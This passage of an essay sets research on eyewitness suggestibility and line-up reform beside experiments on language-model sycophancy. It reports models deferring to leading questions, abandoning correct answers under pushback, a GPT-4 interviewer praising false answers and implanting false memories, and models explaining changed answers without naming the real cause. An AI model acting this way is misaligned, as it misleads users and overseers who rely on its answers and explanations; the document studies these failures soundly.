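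*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people can't make sense of talking to a chatbot without attributing the speech to the chatbot itself. On this view, we must either extend the idea of responsibility to machines or deny that their output is real speech, and the paper favors extending it. This may describe conversation well, but it doesn't help the night manager, who can't recover damages from a chatbot.

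Sparrow and colleagues want people to be able to trace testimony to a human being even when AI is used. The law can do this without deciding whether the chatbot asserted anything, by holding whoever relies on an output responsible for a specific part of the process. The detective can be responsible for the file and the question, the developer for what it told customers about accuracy, and the prosecutor for offering the accusation without any test of how often such accusations are right.

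## Experiments on human eyewitnesses

Psychologists have measured how often human witnesses accuse the right person, but nobody knows how often a chatbot does so after reading a burglary file. They stage an event, or show a film of one, and compare what people report with what happened. Their experiments also show which ways of questioning witnesses make the reports worse, and police forces and courts have changed some of their procedures in response.

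### What a question adds to a memory

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, varying only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 mph on average, those who read "hit" estimated 34.0, and those who read "contacted" estimated 31.8. The cars' actual speed affected the estimates much less. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the estimates averaged 37.7 mph for the crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one of the two at 40 mph.

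The verb might only have swayed students who were unsure between two speeds, without changing what they remembered. So Loftus and Palmer showed a film of a crash to another 150 students. They asked 50 of them about the cars' speed using the verb "smashed", asked 50 using "hit", and did not ask the other 50 about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether there had been broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed. Among students who had given similar speeds, those in the "smashed" group still reported glass more often than those in the "hit" group, so the verb had affected more than their speed estimates.

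Loftus and Palmer proposed that what a witness perceives and what she learns afterwards can merge into one memory, until she can't tell which source a detail came from. Psychologists call the resulting errors the *misinformation effect*, and the failure to tell the sources apart *source confusion*. *Prototype Effect and the Persuasiveness of Generalizations* offers another explanation for the speed estimates, that the word "smash" may bring to mind a typical smash, which then overshadows the actual one. In both explanations, part of the witness's answer comes from the interviewer's wording.

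Even a one-word change in a question can increase false reports. In a later experiment described in *Perceptual Load Affects Eyewitness Accuracy and Susceptibility to Leading Questions*, asking about "the" broken headlight instead of "a" broken headlight raised false reports from 7% to 18%. In two experiments reported in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* (2023), witnesses accepted a false detail more often when they encountered it repeatedly, but the number of people it came from made no difference.

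If the detective mentions the back door and the neighbour later "remembers" the manager standing there, her testimony may only repeat the detective's suspicion. An oath doesn't help, because she believes what she says. Courts limit leading questions from the lawyer who calls a witness, but the police may have questioned her several times before the trial. The useful safeguards apply during those earlier interviews. Interviewers should ask each witness to describe what happened in her own words before asking anything specific, and they should hold back what they already know. They should also keep witnesses apart and record everything, so that the defence can find out who mentioned the door first.

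### Yielding and shifting

Some people resist suggestion better than others. The forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson devised a test to measure this. An interviewer reads out a story about a woman robbed on holiday in Spain, asks the listener to recall everything they can, and then asks twenty questions, fifteen of which are misleading. Some of the misleading questions prompt the listener to agree with a false detail, and others offer a choice between two wrong answers. The interviewer then tells the listener, regardless of how they answered, that they made a number of errors and must answer the questions again, more accurately.

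*Yield* is the number of misleading suggestions the person accepts in the first round. *Shift* is the number of answers, out of all twenty, that change after the criticism, whether for better or worse. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (Hein, Scheuble and colleagues, 2021) reports an average yield of 4.6 and shift of 2.9 for a sample of 157 people from the British general population. In Gudjonsson's early data the two scores were only weakly correlated, so someone who rejects misleading suggestions may still change their answers when criticized.

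Praise also affects the two scores differently. In *Reducing interrogative suggestibility*, Szpitalak and Polczyk (2020) had people write down their greatest achievements and then gave them flattering feedback. Telling them they had a good memory reduced both yield and shift, while telling them they were independent-minded reduced only shift.

Scores also depend on the setting. When Hein and colleagues gave the test online to 560 German students, the average yield fell to 1.4 and the average shift to 1.8. The students could read the story at their own pace, saw "I do not know" among the possible answers, and received criticism on a screen instead of from a person. The study can't separate the effects of these differences, but an interviewer can easily offer "I do not know" as an answer.

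*Interrogative Suggestibility* (Gudjonsson, 1984) compared twelve defendants who had confessed and then retracted with eight who had denied everything despite forensic evidence against them. The first group was significantly more suggestible, but it also had lower IQs, and with only twenty people it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Still, the research gave courts a way to discuss suggestibility, which they had tended to leave to jurors' common sense. In 1991 the English Court of Appeal quashed Engin Raghip's conviction for murdering a policeman after considering psychological evidence, some of it from Gudjonsson, that Raghip was unusually suggestible. Suggestibility has counterparts in language models, which may accept a false premise in a prompt or drop a correct answer when the user objects.

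### A chatbot as interviewer

Police could also use a model to question human witnesses. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, tested this in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of fifty. One group had no interview. Another filled in a survey of 25 questions, five of which contained false details, such as a car that the robbers never had. A third got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script.

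The last group got them from a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. When a participant agreed that there had been a camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", the chatbot called the answer correct, explained why the camera mattered and praised the participant's attention to detail. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

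| Interview | False memories out of five, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so putting the questions in a chat window seems to have had little effect. The comments had a larger effect, bringing false memories to 36.4% of the possible total. That figure is a share of answers, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of people. Errors nearly doubled over the week in the group that had no interview, perhaps because the memory test itself had asked about the false details.

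The researchers wrote the misleading questions and instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false details, so the experiment measures how much harm a badly instructed interviewer can do. It did not include a human interviewer making the same comments, so it can't show that a chatbot is worse than a careless officer. A police force could instruct a chatbot to ask open questions and never comment on an answer, and the transcript would show whether it had complied. Someone would need to test a chatbot with those instructions before relying on it.

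### The cognitive interview

A neutral interviewer avoids introducing false details but may not learn much from the witness. In the 1980s the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the *cognitive interview* to help witnesses remember more without suggesting anything to them. The interviewer asks witnesses to picture the place again and recall how they felt, to report everything, however trivial it seems, to go through the events in a different order, and to describe them as someone standing elsewhere would have seen them. Later versions put more emphasis on letting witnesses do most of the talking.

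In a 1985 experiment, Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues had 89 students watch police training films of violent crimes, and experienced officers interviewed them two days later. Students given a cognitive interview reported an average of about 41 correct details and seven wrong ones, while those given a standard police interview reported about 29 and six. Amina Memon and colleagues reviewed the later experiments in 2010 and also found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors.

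In a field test, Miami detectives trained in the cognitive interview got 47% more information from witnesses than they had before training. Police in England and Wales have taught parts of the method since the early 1990s. However, it takes time, which officers at busy crime scenes often lack, and it works only on someone who has a memory of the event to search.

### Line-ups as experiments

*Applied Eyewitness Testimony Research* (Wells, 1978) divides the influences on a witness into two groups. Investigators control *system variables*, such as the instructions they give and the people they put in a line-up. They can't control *estimator variables*, such as the lighting, the distance, or how long the witness saw the culprit. Wells thought research on system variables would generally be more useful, because police can change a bad procedure before it causes a mistake, while knowledge about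 poor lighting only helps a court discount the testimony afterwards.

DNA testing later showed how much the procedures mattered. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that DNA testing had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States since 1989, and that mistaken eyewitnesses had played a part in over 70% of them. These figures don't give an error rate for eyewitnesses, because nobody knows how many correct identifications witnesses made over the same years. Wixted and Wells believe that nearly all of the mistaken witnesses were honest, so the threat of a perjury charge could not have prevented their mistakes.

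They treat a line-up as an experiment. The police have a hypothesis, that their suspect is the culprit, and a good line-up gives that hypothesis a chance to fail. This leads to five rules:

- Include only one suspect, along with at least five *fillers*, people whom the police know to be innocent.
- Choose fillers so that the suspect doesn't stand out.
- Warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
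- Have someone run the line-up who doesn't know which person is the suspect.
- Record how confident the witness is as soon as she chooses.

If everyone in a line-up is a suspect, a witness who guesses will always pick somebody the police can charge. Adding fillers, who are known to be innocent, helps only if they are plausible. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault he did not commit. He had become a suspect because he looked like a sketch made with the victim's help, so he was almost certain to look like her attacker too. When police find a suspect this way, the fillers also need to resemble the sketch. To test whether a line-up is fair, researchers give the witness's description to people who weren't at the scene. If they can pick out the suspect, the line-up is unfair, because a witness who remembers only her own description could pick him out too.

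The rule about who runs the line-up is called *blind administration*. In a 2001 experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe, which Wixted and Wells describe, some of the people running line-ups wrongly believed that the culprit stood in a particular position. Witnesses who chose the person in that position were much more confident when the person running the line-up held this belief than when that person had no expectation, even though everyone running a line-up had been told to keep to a neutral script. A small police force can get similar protection without a second officer by putting the photographs in folders and shuffling them, so that the officer can't see which one the witness is looking at.

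### Praise and false confidence

The case for recording a witness's confidence immediately rests largely on a 1998 experiment by Wells and Amy Bradfield. They showed people a poor-quality security video of a man and then a set of photographs that did not include him. Everyone picked someone, so all the identifications were wrong. The experimenters told some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect", then asked everyone how certain they had been when they chose. People who had heard the remark remembered being much more certain than those who had not.

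According to Wixted and Wells, a 2014 analysis of many such studies found an effect of about one standard deviation on mistaken witnesses, which is large for a single sentence. The remark also led witnesses to report a better view and closer attention. It affected accurate witnesses less, so feedback made accurate and mistaken witnesses harder to tell apart. Asking witnesses whether the remark had influenced them did not reveal who had been affected, because those who said it had not were influenced just as much.

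The same thing can happen in a real case. Jennifer Thompson looked at a set of photographs for nearly five minutes before saying of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her, and at his trial in 1985 she was certain that he had raped her. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, when she knew she had been wrong, Thompson still wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first picked out his photograph. If a lawyer had cross-examined her about her original doubts, she would have sincerely given a mistaken answer that only a record from the day could have corrected.

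### When confidence predicts accuracy

Psychologists used to tell courts that a witness's confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy. They relied on correlations between the two, which were often around 0.4 or lower. Wixted and Wells argue that correlation is the wrong measure, because a court wants to know how likely a suspect is to be guilty when a witness has picked him with a given level of confidence.

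They reanalysed fifteen experiments that used comparable confidence scales and line-ups designed to be fair, and that recorded confidence soon after the choice. When witnesses put their confidence at 90 to 100%, the suspect they picked was the culprit in 97.1% of cases on average. At 0 to 20% confidence, the figure was 63.7%. Half of the line-ups in such experiments usually contain the culprit, so if witnesses picked at random, half of the suspects they picked would be culprits.

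Part of the improvement comes from leaving out witnesses who picked a filler, since the police already know they are wrong. Suppose 100 very confident witnesses look at six-person line-ups, and 85 correctly pick the culprit while the other 15 pick someone from a line-up without him. If the line-ups are fair, about one in six of those mistakes, or 2.5, falls on the innocent suspect, so the accuracy for suspects is 85 / 87.5, or 97%. If the line-ups are so unfair that all 15 mistakes fall on the suspect, accuracy drops back to 85%.

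Unfair line-ups do have this effect. In a 2016 experiment by Colloff and colleagues, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the line-up had that feature, very confident witnesses were right about 66% of the time, compared with about 86% when everyone had it or no one visibly did. The 86% figure is a problem for Wixted and Wells because it is well below 97% even though the line-ups were fair, and they acknowledge that they have no obvious explanation for it.

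Their averages also depend on how often the police have the right suspect. If half of line-ups contain the culprit, the 97.1% accuracy of very confident choices corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 33, and the 63.7% accuracy of hesitant ones to a ratio of about 1.8. If one line-up in five contains the culprit, very confident choices are right about 89% of the time and hesitant ones about 30%. Wixted and Wells therefore suggest that police should have some objective evidence against a person before putting that person in a line-up.

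They think confidence predicts accuracy this well because it normally follows the strength of a memory. In a fair line-up, usually only the culprit's face matches the witness's memory strongly, and she has learned from everyday life that a strong match is usually correct. An encouraging remark from an officer makes her more confident without making the match any stronger. It takes separate experiments to find out whether a model's stated confidence depends on anything comparable.

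Critics have objected mainly to how far these results apply. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Convicting with confidence?*, warn against relying too much on eyewitness confidence, and Loftus and her colleague Rachel Greenspan have pointed out that police practice is uneven. A high average from good line-ups is weak evidence about a department that doesn't hold them. But Laura Mickes and two colleagues noted that more confident witnesses are more accurate even when procedures are poor, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. A detective in such a department might still use confidence to rank witnesses, but not to work out how often the most confident ones are wrong.

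Researchers still dispute how much estimator variables, such as distance and lighting, affect the accuracy of confident witnesses. Wixted and Wells's claim implies that a very confident witness should be accurate even if she saw the culprit from far away or in bad light. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025) describes the findings since 2017 as mixed. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (2025) argues that accuracy at high confidence declines only somewhat in poor conditions, because far fewer witnesses become highly confident. That is plausible, but the police data behind part of the argument can't settle it. In one such study, researchers knew that the fillers were innocent but not whether each suspect was guilty, as BuzzFeed News' *Study Of Houston Robberies Finds That Eyewitnesses Are Surprisingly Reliable*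 explains. It is therefore safer to treat 97% as the accuracy that careful procedure can achieve than as the accuracy of any particular witness.

### Testing a memory once

Loftus and Brandon Garrett, two of the critics, agree with Wixted and Wells that police should never repeat an identification procedure with the same witness and suspect. The four make this recommendation in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* (2021). A line-up leaves the witness with a memory of the faces in it. When she sees the suspect again, he looks more familiar, and she may not realise that she recognises him from the line-up rather than the crime, so a second test does not provide independent evidence.

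The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* (2021) describes the case of Charles Flores, whom a Texas jury sentenced to death. Before the trial, a witness gave a description of the culprit that did not fit Flores, and she did not pick him out of a line-up. At the trial, she was certain he was the man. John Wixted says that her evidence, properly understood, points towards innocence, because she rejected Flores before she identified him.

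Courts find this difficult to accept because a witness pointing at the defendant is a traditional part of a trial. In most cases, the courtroom identification is at least the witness's second test. It is a bad test by every rule for line-ups, because there is one suspect, he is sitting next to his lawyer, and everyone in the room knows who he is. Massachusetts decided in 2014 that a witness who has never identified the defendant before may do so in court only if there is good reason, and New Jersey followed in 2023.

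### What jurors believe

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that jurors need help spotting mistaken eyewitnesses. Around 1980, Wells, Rod Lindsay and colleagues staged thefts in front of unsuspecting people, asked them to identify the thief, and had mock jurors watch their cross-examination. In the first of these studies, the jurors believed about 80% of the witnesses, whether or not the identification was correct. In another, the researchers varied how well witnesses could see the thief. Witnesses were right 33% of the time in the worst conditions, 50% in intermediate ones and 74% in the best, while jurors believed 62%, 66% and 77% of them, so the jurors were far too trusting except when witnesses had a good view.

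In 1988 Brian Cutler, Steven Penrod and Thomas Stuve showed mock jurors a filmed robbery trial and varied ten features of the evidence, including whether the robber wore a disguise and whether the line-up was fair. The jurors relied heavily on the witness's confidence, which had a clearer effect on them than features that are better guides to accuracy.

Cross-examination can even contribute to the problem. Wixted and Wells cite a 1981 experiment in which witnesses who expected cross-examination and prepared for it became more confident, probably because going over the event repeatedly made it come to mind more easily. Cross-examination can still help expose a liar or a witness who had no view of the event, but it is a weak test for honest mistakes, and jurors need to know what the witness said before anyone helped her prepare.

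### From *Manson* to *Henderson*

The US Supreme Court set the constitutional standard for eyewitness identifications before most of these experiments. In *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977), an undercover officer bought heroin through a partly open door in Connecticut. A colleague left a single photograph on the officer's desk, and two days after the purchase the officer identified the man in it as the seller. The Court accepted that showing one photograph was suggestive and unnecessary, but allowed the identification because it seemed reliable. Judges were to weigh five factors against the effect of the suggestive procedure: the witness's opportunity to see the culprit, her attention, the accuracy of her earlier description, her certainty, and the time between the crime and the identification.

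Wells and Bradfield's experiment exposed a flaw in this test. Judges usually learn from the witness herself how good her view was, how closely she paid attention and how certain she was, and one encouraging remark inflates her account of all three. The more the police suggest an answer, the more reliable the identification can appear, and the easier it is for a judge to excuse the suggestion.

New Jersey's supreme court replaced the test for the state's courts in *State v. Henderson* (2011). A witness to a killing had hesitated over a set of photographs, then identified Larry Henderson after investigators who weren't supposed to be involved came in and urged him on. The court appointed a retired judge to review the research, and he heard from several experts. Under the new rules, a defendant who can show some evidence of suggestion gets a pretrial hearing on both system and estimator variables.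 Judges can exclude the identification, but more often they let jurors hear it and give them detailed instructions on what causes eyewitnesses to make mistakes.

Other reforms have dealt with the line-up itself. *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), a National Academies report by a committee of scientists and lawyers, recommended blind administration, standard instructions, video recording and an immediate statement of the witness's confidence. The US Justice Department drew on Wixted and Wells's work for its guidelines. Federal constitutional law has changed less. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to require a hearing on an identification's reliability when the police had not arranged the suggestive circumstances, and left such cases to cross-examination and the jury.

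The remaining argument is over what to tell jurors about a witness's confidence. New Jersey's 2012 jury instructions described confidence as "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". Wixted and Wells think this is true of confidence at trial but not of confidence recorded at a fair first line-up. A juror who follows the instruction may ignore a witness's early certainty, which can be good evidence of guilt. The juror may also ignore early doubt, which might have prevented Cotton's conviction.

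General warnings can also make jurors more suspicious of eyewitnesses without helping them tell which ones to believe. In 2015 Athan Papailiou and two colleagues showed 335 mock jurors a murder trial with either strong or weak identification evidence, and gave some of them New Jersey's instructions. The instructions reduced convictions about as much when the evidence was strong as when it was weak.

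## Experiments on models: leading questions and pressure

A detective can lead a chatbot as easily as he can lead a witness. He can type that the night manager probably burgled the shop and ask whether the model agrees, instead of asking who did it. If the model would agree regardless of who did it, its answer would be worthless. Even a much weaker tendency to agree changes what the detective should conclude from the answer.

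In the earlier example, the chatbot's accusation had a likelihood ratio of 9, which raised the probability of the manager's guilt from 20% to about 69%. Suppose that ratio holds for a neutral question, and that a leading question raises the rate of false accusations from 10% to 30% but leaves the rate of correct ones at 90%. The ratio then falls to 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds of guilt rise from 0.25 to only 0.75, a probability of about 43%. In 1,000 such burglaries, the chatbot would still make 180 correct accusations, but the false ones would rise from 80 to 240. The accusation would be worded the same way in either case, so a jury that heard only the answer could not tell whether the probability of guilt was 69% or 43%.

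It can be quite informative when the model rejects a suggestion. Suppose that, when asked the leading question, the model accuses the manager in 98% of cases where he is guilty and 30% where he is innocent. If it then declines to accuse him, the probability that he is guilty drops from 20% to below 1%, compared with about 3% if it declines after the neutral question. So leading questions can help the detective if he knows these rates and is trying to disprove his own suspicion.

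Ordinary users rarely ask with that in mind. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about their health, and found that some of the questions were leading. In 55% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so a badly worded question often had no follow-up that might have corrected it.

### Deference and capitulation

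Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with its user *sycophancy*. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show that the word covers two behaviours. In *deference*, a model shifts its answer towards a claim already in the prompt. In *capitulation*, a model abandons its earlier answer because the user objects.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of open models from five lines of development. The lines start from *base models*, which have had no post-training. The other checkpoints come from later stages: training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the finished release. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers recorded the probability that a checkpoint gave to each lettered option, both with the question alone and with one added sentence, such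 as "I think the answer is B."

From these probabilities they calculated two numbers:

gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

The *gap* is how strongly the model prefers its own answer to the suggested one, and the *push* is how much the suggestion reduces that gap. A *flip* happens when the model switches to the suggested answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

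Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and option B 10%. The correct answer is eight times as likely as B, and the log of that ratio is ln 8, or 2.08. Suggesting B cuts the ratio to two, which lowers the log by 1.39, and the model keeps its answer. Another model starts with 50% for the correct answer and 25% for B, a ratio of two. The same shift cuts its ratio to one half, and the model flips to B. The suggestion influenced both models equally, but someone counting only flips would call the first resistant and the second sycophantic.

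This distinction matters because post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy changed far less. Finished models therefore flipped less often than base models when the prompt contained the suggestion, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as much. A larger lead also makes a model less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user is right, so a low flip rate is not necessarily a good sign.

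Every base model already showed deference, moving further towards an answer from a professor of the subject than towards one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues picked ten such comparisons. Across four sets of questions, base models and the finished models trained from them ranked the suggestions the same way in 196 of 200 cases. But much of the effect did not depend on who was speaking. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which gives no information about which option is correct, moved models at least half as far as the professor's statement did.

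To test capitulation, the researchers let the model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers and almost never dropped them on the fifth of questions where they were firmest. The finished models dropped more than half of their loosely held correct answers. Even on their firmest fifth, they dropped between 6% and 52%, depending on the model.

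Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is X" on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. Every post-trained version of OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers after such a reply, while Qwen 2.5's finished version gave up only about a quarter. This suggests that whether post-training leads to capitulation depends on how the developer does it.

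The claim that capitulation comes from post-training needs some qualification. One base model, Llama 3.1, followed a named alternative about half the time, no matter how firm its original answer was. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Genadi and others in which small base models gave way to a bare challenge about half the time. Yao and colleagues' own main tests used models of seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards, and measured only the first letter of the answer. A model that reasons before it answers may behave differently.

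### How far the human comparison goes

Deference resembles what Gudjonsson called yield, accepting a false suggestion in a question, and capitulation resembles what he called shift, changing answers after criticism. The resemblance is useful for designing tests because Gudjonsson found the two scores only weakly correlated in people, and models too can do well under one kind of pressure and badly under another. A developer who tests only one has therefore not shown that a model resists suggestion.

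Beyond that, the similarity is mostly in the wording. Gudjonsson's listeners had heard a story, so each false detail competed with their memory of it. The models in Yao and colleagues' experiments had witnessed no event and answered general questions from their training. Gudjonsson's Shift score also counts every changed answer, including improvements, while the capitulation figures count only correct answers that a model dropped. A person who accepts a false detail may go on to remember it as part of the story, whereas a conversation changes only the model's context, not its trained weights.

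People and models may also give way for different reasons. A person under criticism may be anxious or want to please. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) offers an explanation for models that doesn't involve such feelings. A user who agreed would be unlikely to ask "Are you sure?", so the question is a hint that the answer may be wrong. Taking the hint would be sensible up to a point, but a model that weighed it as evidence should give up loosely held answers much more readily than firm ones. Several of the models Yao and colleagues tested did not.

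### "Right?" and "maybe?"

People often suggest an answer by adding a tag such as "right?" to the end of a sentence. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured the effect in 106 models released over about four years. The questions concerned 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take. Parikh asked about both options in every decision so that a model's preference for one cat name, for example, would cancel out. Parikh also told the models to reply only yes or no.

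Each question had a neutral version, a version ending in "right?" and a version ending in "maybe?". Parikh also worded the question itself in three ways. These are the average shares of replies that agreed:

| Neutral question | Neutral | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both Luna and Willow | 31% | 29% | 59% |
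| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Nearly every model agreed more often when the question had the tentative tag than when it had the confident one, whichever wording Parikh used. Part of the reason may be that the word "maybe" can turn the sentence into a question about whether Luna has any chance of being the better name, and a model could agree to that for both names. The gap was smaller but still present with "Should I go with Luna?", where this reading is less natural.

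Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?" than when the user asked "Is Luna the better choice?", while newer models tended to agree less. Among OpenAI's models, adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. Among Anthropic's, it raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku and lowered it by 39 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The effect reversed in this way in five of the six model families that Parikh followed, the exception being DeepSeek's. Some of the older models' agreement was just a tendency to answer yes, because it shrank when Parikh replaced yes and no with letters.

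Developers have at most taught newer models to resist a particular wording, rather than leading questions in general. When Parikh stated the preference without a tag ("I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?"), agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

Even the resistance to "right?" depends on the neutral question chosen for comparison. With "Is Luna the better choice?", 35 models agreed significantly less after the tag and 8 agreed significantly more. When the neutral question named both cats, 14 agreed less and 12 agreed more. With "Should I go with Luna?", 81 agreed less and none agreed more. The results differ because the neutral wording itself changes how often a model says yes. Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes to 24% of the neutral questions in the first wording, 2% when both options were named and 59% in the last. A model that says yes 2% of the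 time has little room to agree less when the tag is added. A developer's claim that its model withstands leading questions therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the neutral question it used for comparison.

None of Parikh's decisions has a correct answer, so agreeing that Luna is a good name is not an error, and the study can't be used to estimate either half of a likelihood ratio. A "no" may also be a refusal to choose. The study's warning about tone does apply to the burglary. A detective who types "maybe it was the manager?" may think he is being careful, but he is still making a suggestion, and tentative suggestions were the more effective kind on matters of taste.

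### When the answer can be wrong

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, made a cleaner comparison by replaying the same conversation with and without a line of pushback from the user. They measured how much more often each of eleven frontier models changed its answer when the pushback was included.

On 240 short moral dilemmas, how often a model gave way to an opposing opinion did not predict how often it gave way to a mild challenge with no opinion. A fairly confident opinion from the user raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38 points, while a mild challenge raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure had an average correlation of about zero. Neither kind raised Claude Opus 5's rate, even on dilemmas where its answers varied without pressure.

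Six models also did arithmetic problems, where a changed answer can be an improvement. Under most of the polite forms of pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculation again in 70% to 91% of replies, compared with 15% when nobody objected, and the great majority of those recalculations ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. A single flip rate would count both models' changed answers as sycophancy. An overseer learns more from what the model does after an objection than from the changed answer alone. The overseer can check a new calculation, but a reversal without one adds almost nothing to the user's own opinion.

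*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) took factual questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings, then pressed a false answer on the model in up to four messages. The messages moved from contradiction to confident assertion, then to insistence, and finally to an appeal to authority. Eight small open models accepted the false answer on 52% to 96% of these questions. Larger versions of Qwen 3.5 accepted it less often. Yao and colleagues cite other studies in which pressure over more turns, up to 25 in one case, overturned more answers.

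These rates depend heavily on the script. When Dutta and colleagues tried twelve other ways of contradicting three of the models, false answers were on average 13 to 29 points less common than with their standard contradiction. The figures show that persistence can work, but an overseer can't use them to predict how often it will work for a user who argues differently.

A model that accepts a false answer may still be able to give the correct one. One version of DeepSeek's R1 accepted the false answer on 62 questions, and when Dutta and colleagues asked again in the same conversation, it answered all of them correctly. Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, recovered on only 8% of the questions where it had accepted the false answer. A reader therefore can't tell from a reply like "You're right, it was the cleaner" whether the model will soon correct itself or keep to the false answer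 for the rest of the conversation.

Models can yield to pressure even when no speaker applies it. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer placed in the context without a speaker changed models' answers 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the same kind of answer from one named speaker. When models explained these changes, they usually gave reasons related to the question and did not mention the inserted line. Wells and Bradfield's witnesses were similarly unable to report how an encouraging remark had affected them.

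### False documents in the context

A convincing false document should sway a model more than a stray line does. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, took 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that five frontier models could reliably answer. For each question, they had a model write a document supporting a wrong answer. When the five models were given the question with the document, they chose the document's answer more than half the time. Only about a third of the replies on these and similar questions mentioned any conflict with what the model otherwise treated as true.

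In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, nearly all replies flagged the least plausible documents, but only about a quarter flagged the most plausible, where an objection would have been most useful. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models in the study also noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their answers. An overseer who sees only the answer would miss the warnings that appear only in the reasoning.

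A model is often right to follow a document that conflicts with its training, because some of that training will be out of date and general knowledge is a poor basis for correcting every file. Luo and colleagues' standard is therefore reasonable. The model may use the document, but it should tell the user that the document conflicts with its training.

The same caution applies to *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which several models wrote and refined false evidence for false news stories. On the hardest stories, GPT-5's average belief in the claim rose from 1.9 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. Human experts also judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, so some of that rise would be expected of a careful reader who could not check the sources. Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by having another model first analyze the possible intent behind the evidence, much as a court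 considers whom a witness has reason to protect.

The burglary file poses a harder problem than any of these tests. Luo and colleagues chose questions that the models could answer without the document, but no model knows from training who was at the back door. If the cleaner's statement is a lie, the chatbot can notice only that it conflicts with something else in the file, such as the rota. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models can sometimes recognise a false passage on a subject they don't know, apparently from inconsistencies within it. GPT-4o identified 88% of such passages when asked directly whether they were misinformation. But that test counted only false passages, so a model that called every passage misinformation would also score well. The Qwen 2.5 results may reflect this problem, since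 its smallest version identified 67% and the next size up only 9%.

### Interview rules for a model

Four rules for questioning human witnesses are worth trying on models, though each needs some adjustment.

The advice to use *neutral wording* also applies to models, and the experiments support it directly. The detective should ask who had the opportunity to commit the burglary, not whether the manager did it. An open question is also safer than a yes-or-no question, because Huang and Zhang found that pressure made models answer "no" more often in a way that did not match their verdicts.

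But a neutral question is not enough if the file contains a note that reads "Suspect: night manager." The note and the question are parts of the same context for a model, so the detective should remove other officers' opinions from the file before uploading it. He should also try several wordings of the question, including one that suggests somebody else, because Parikh's results show that no single wording is a reliable baseline.

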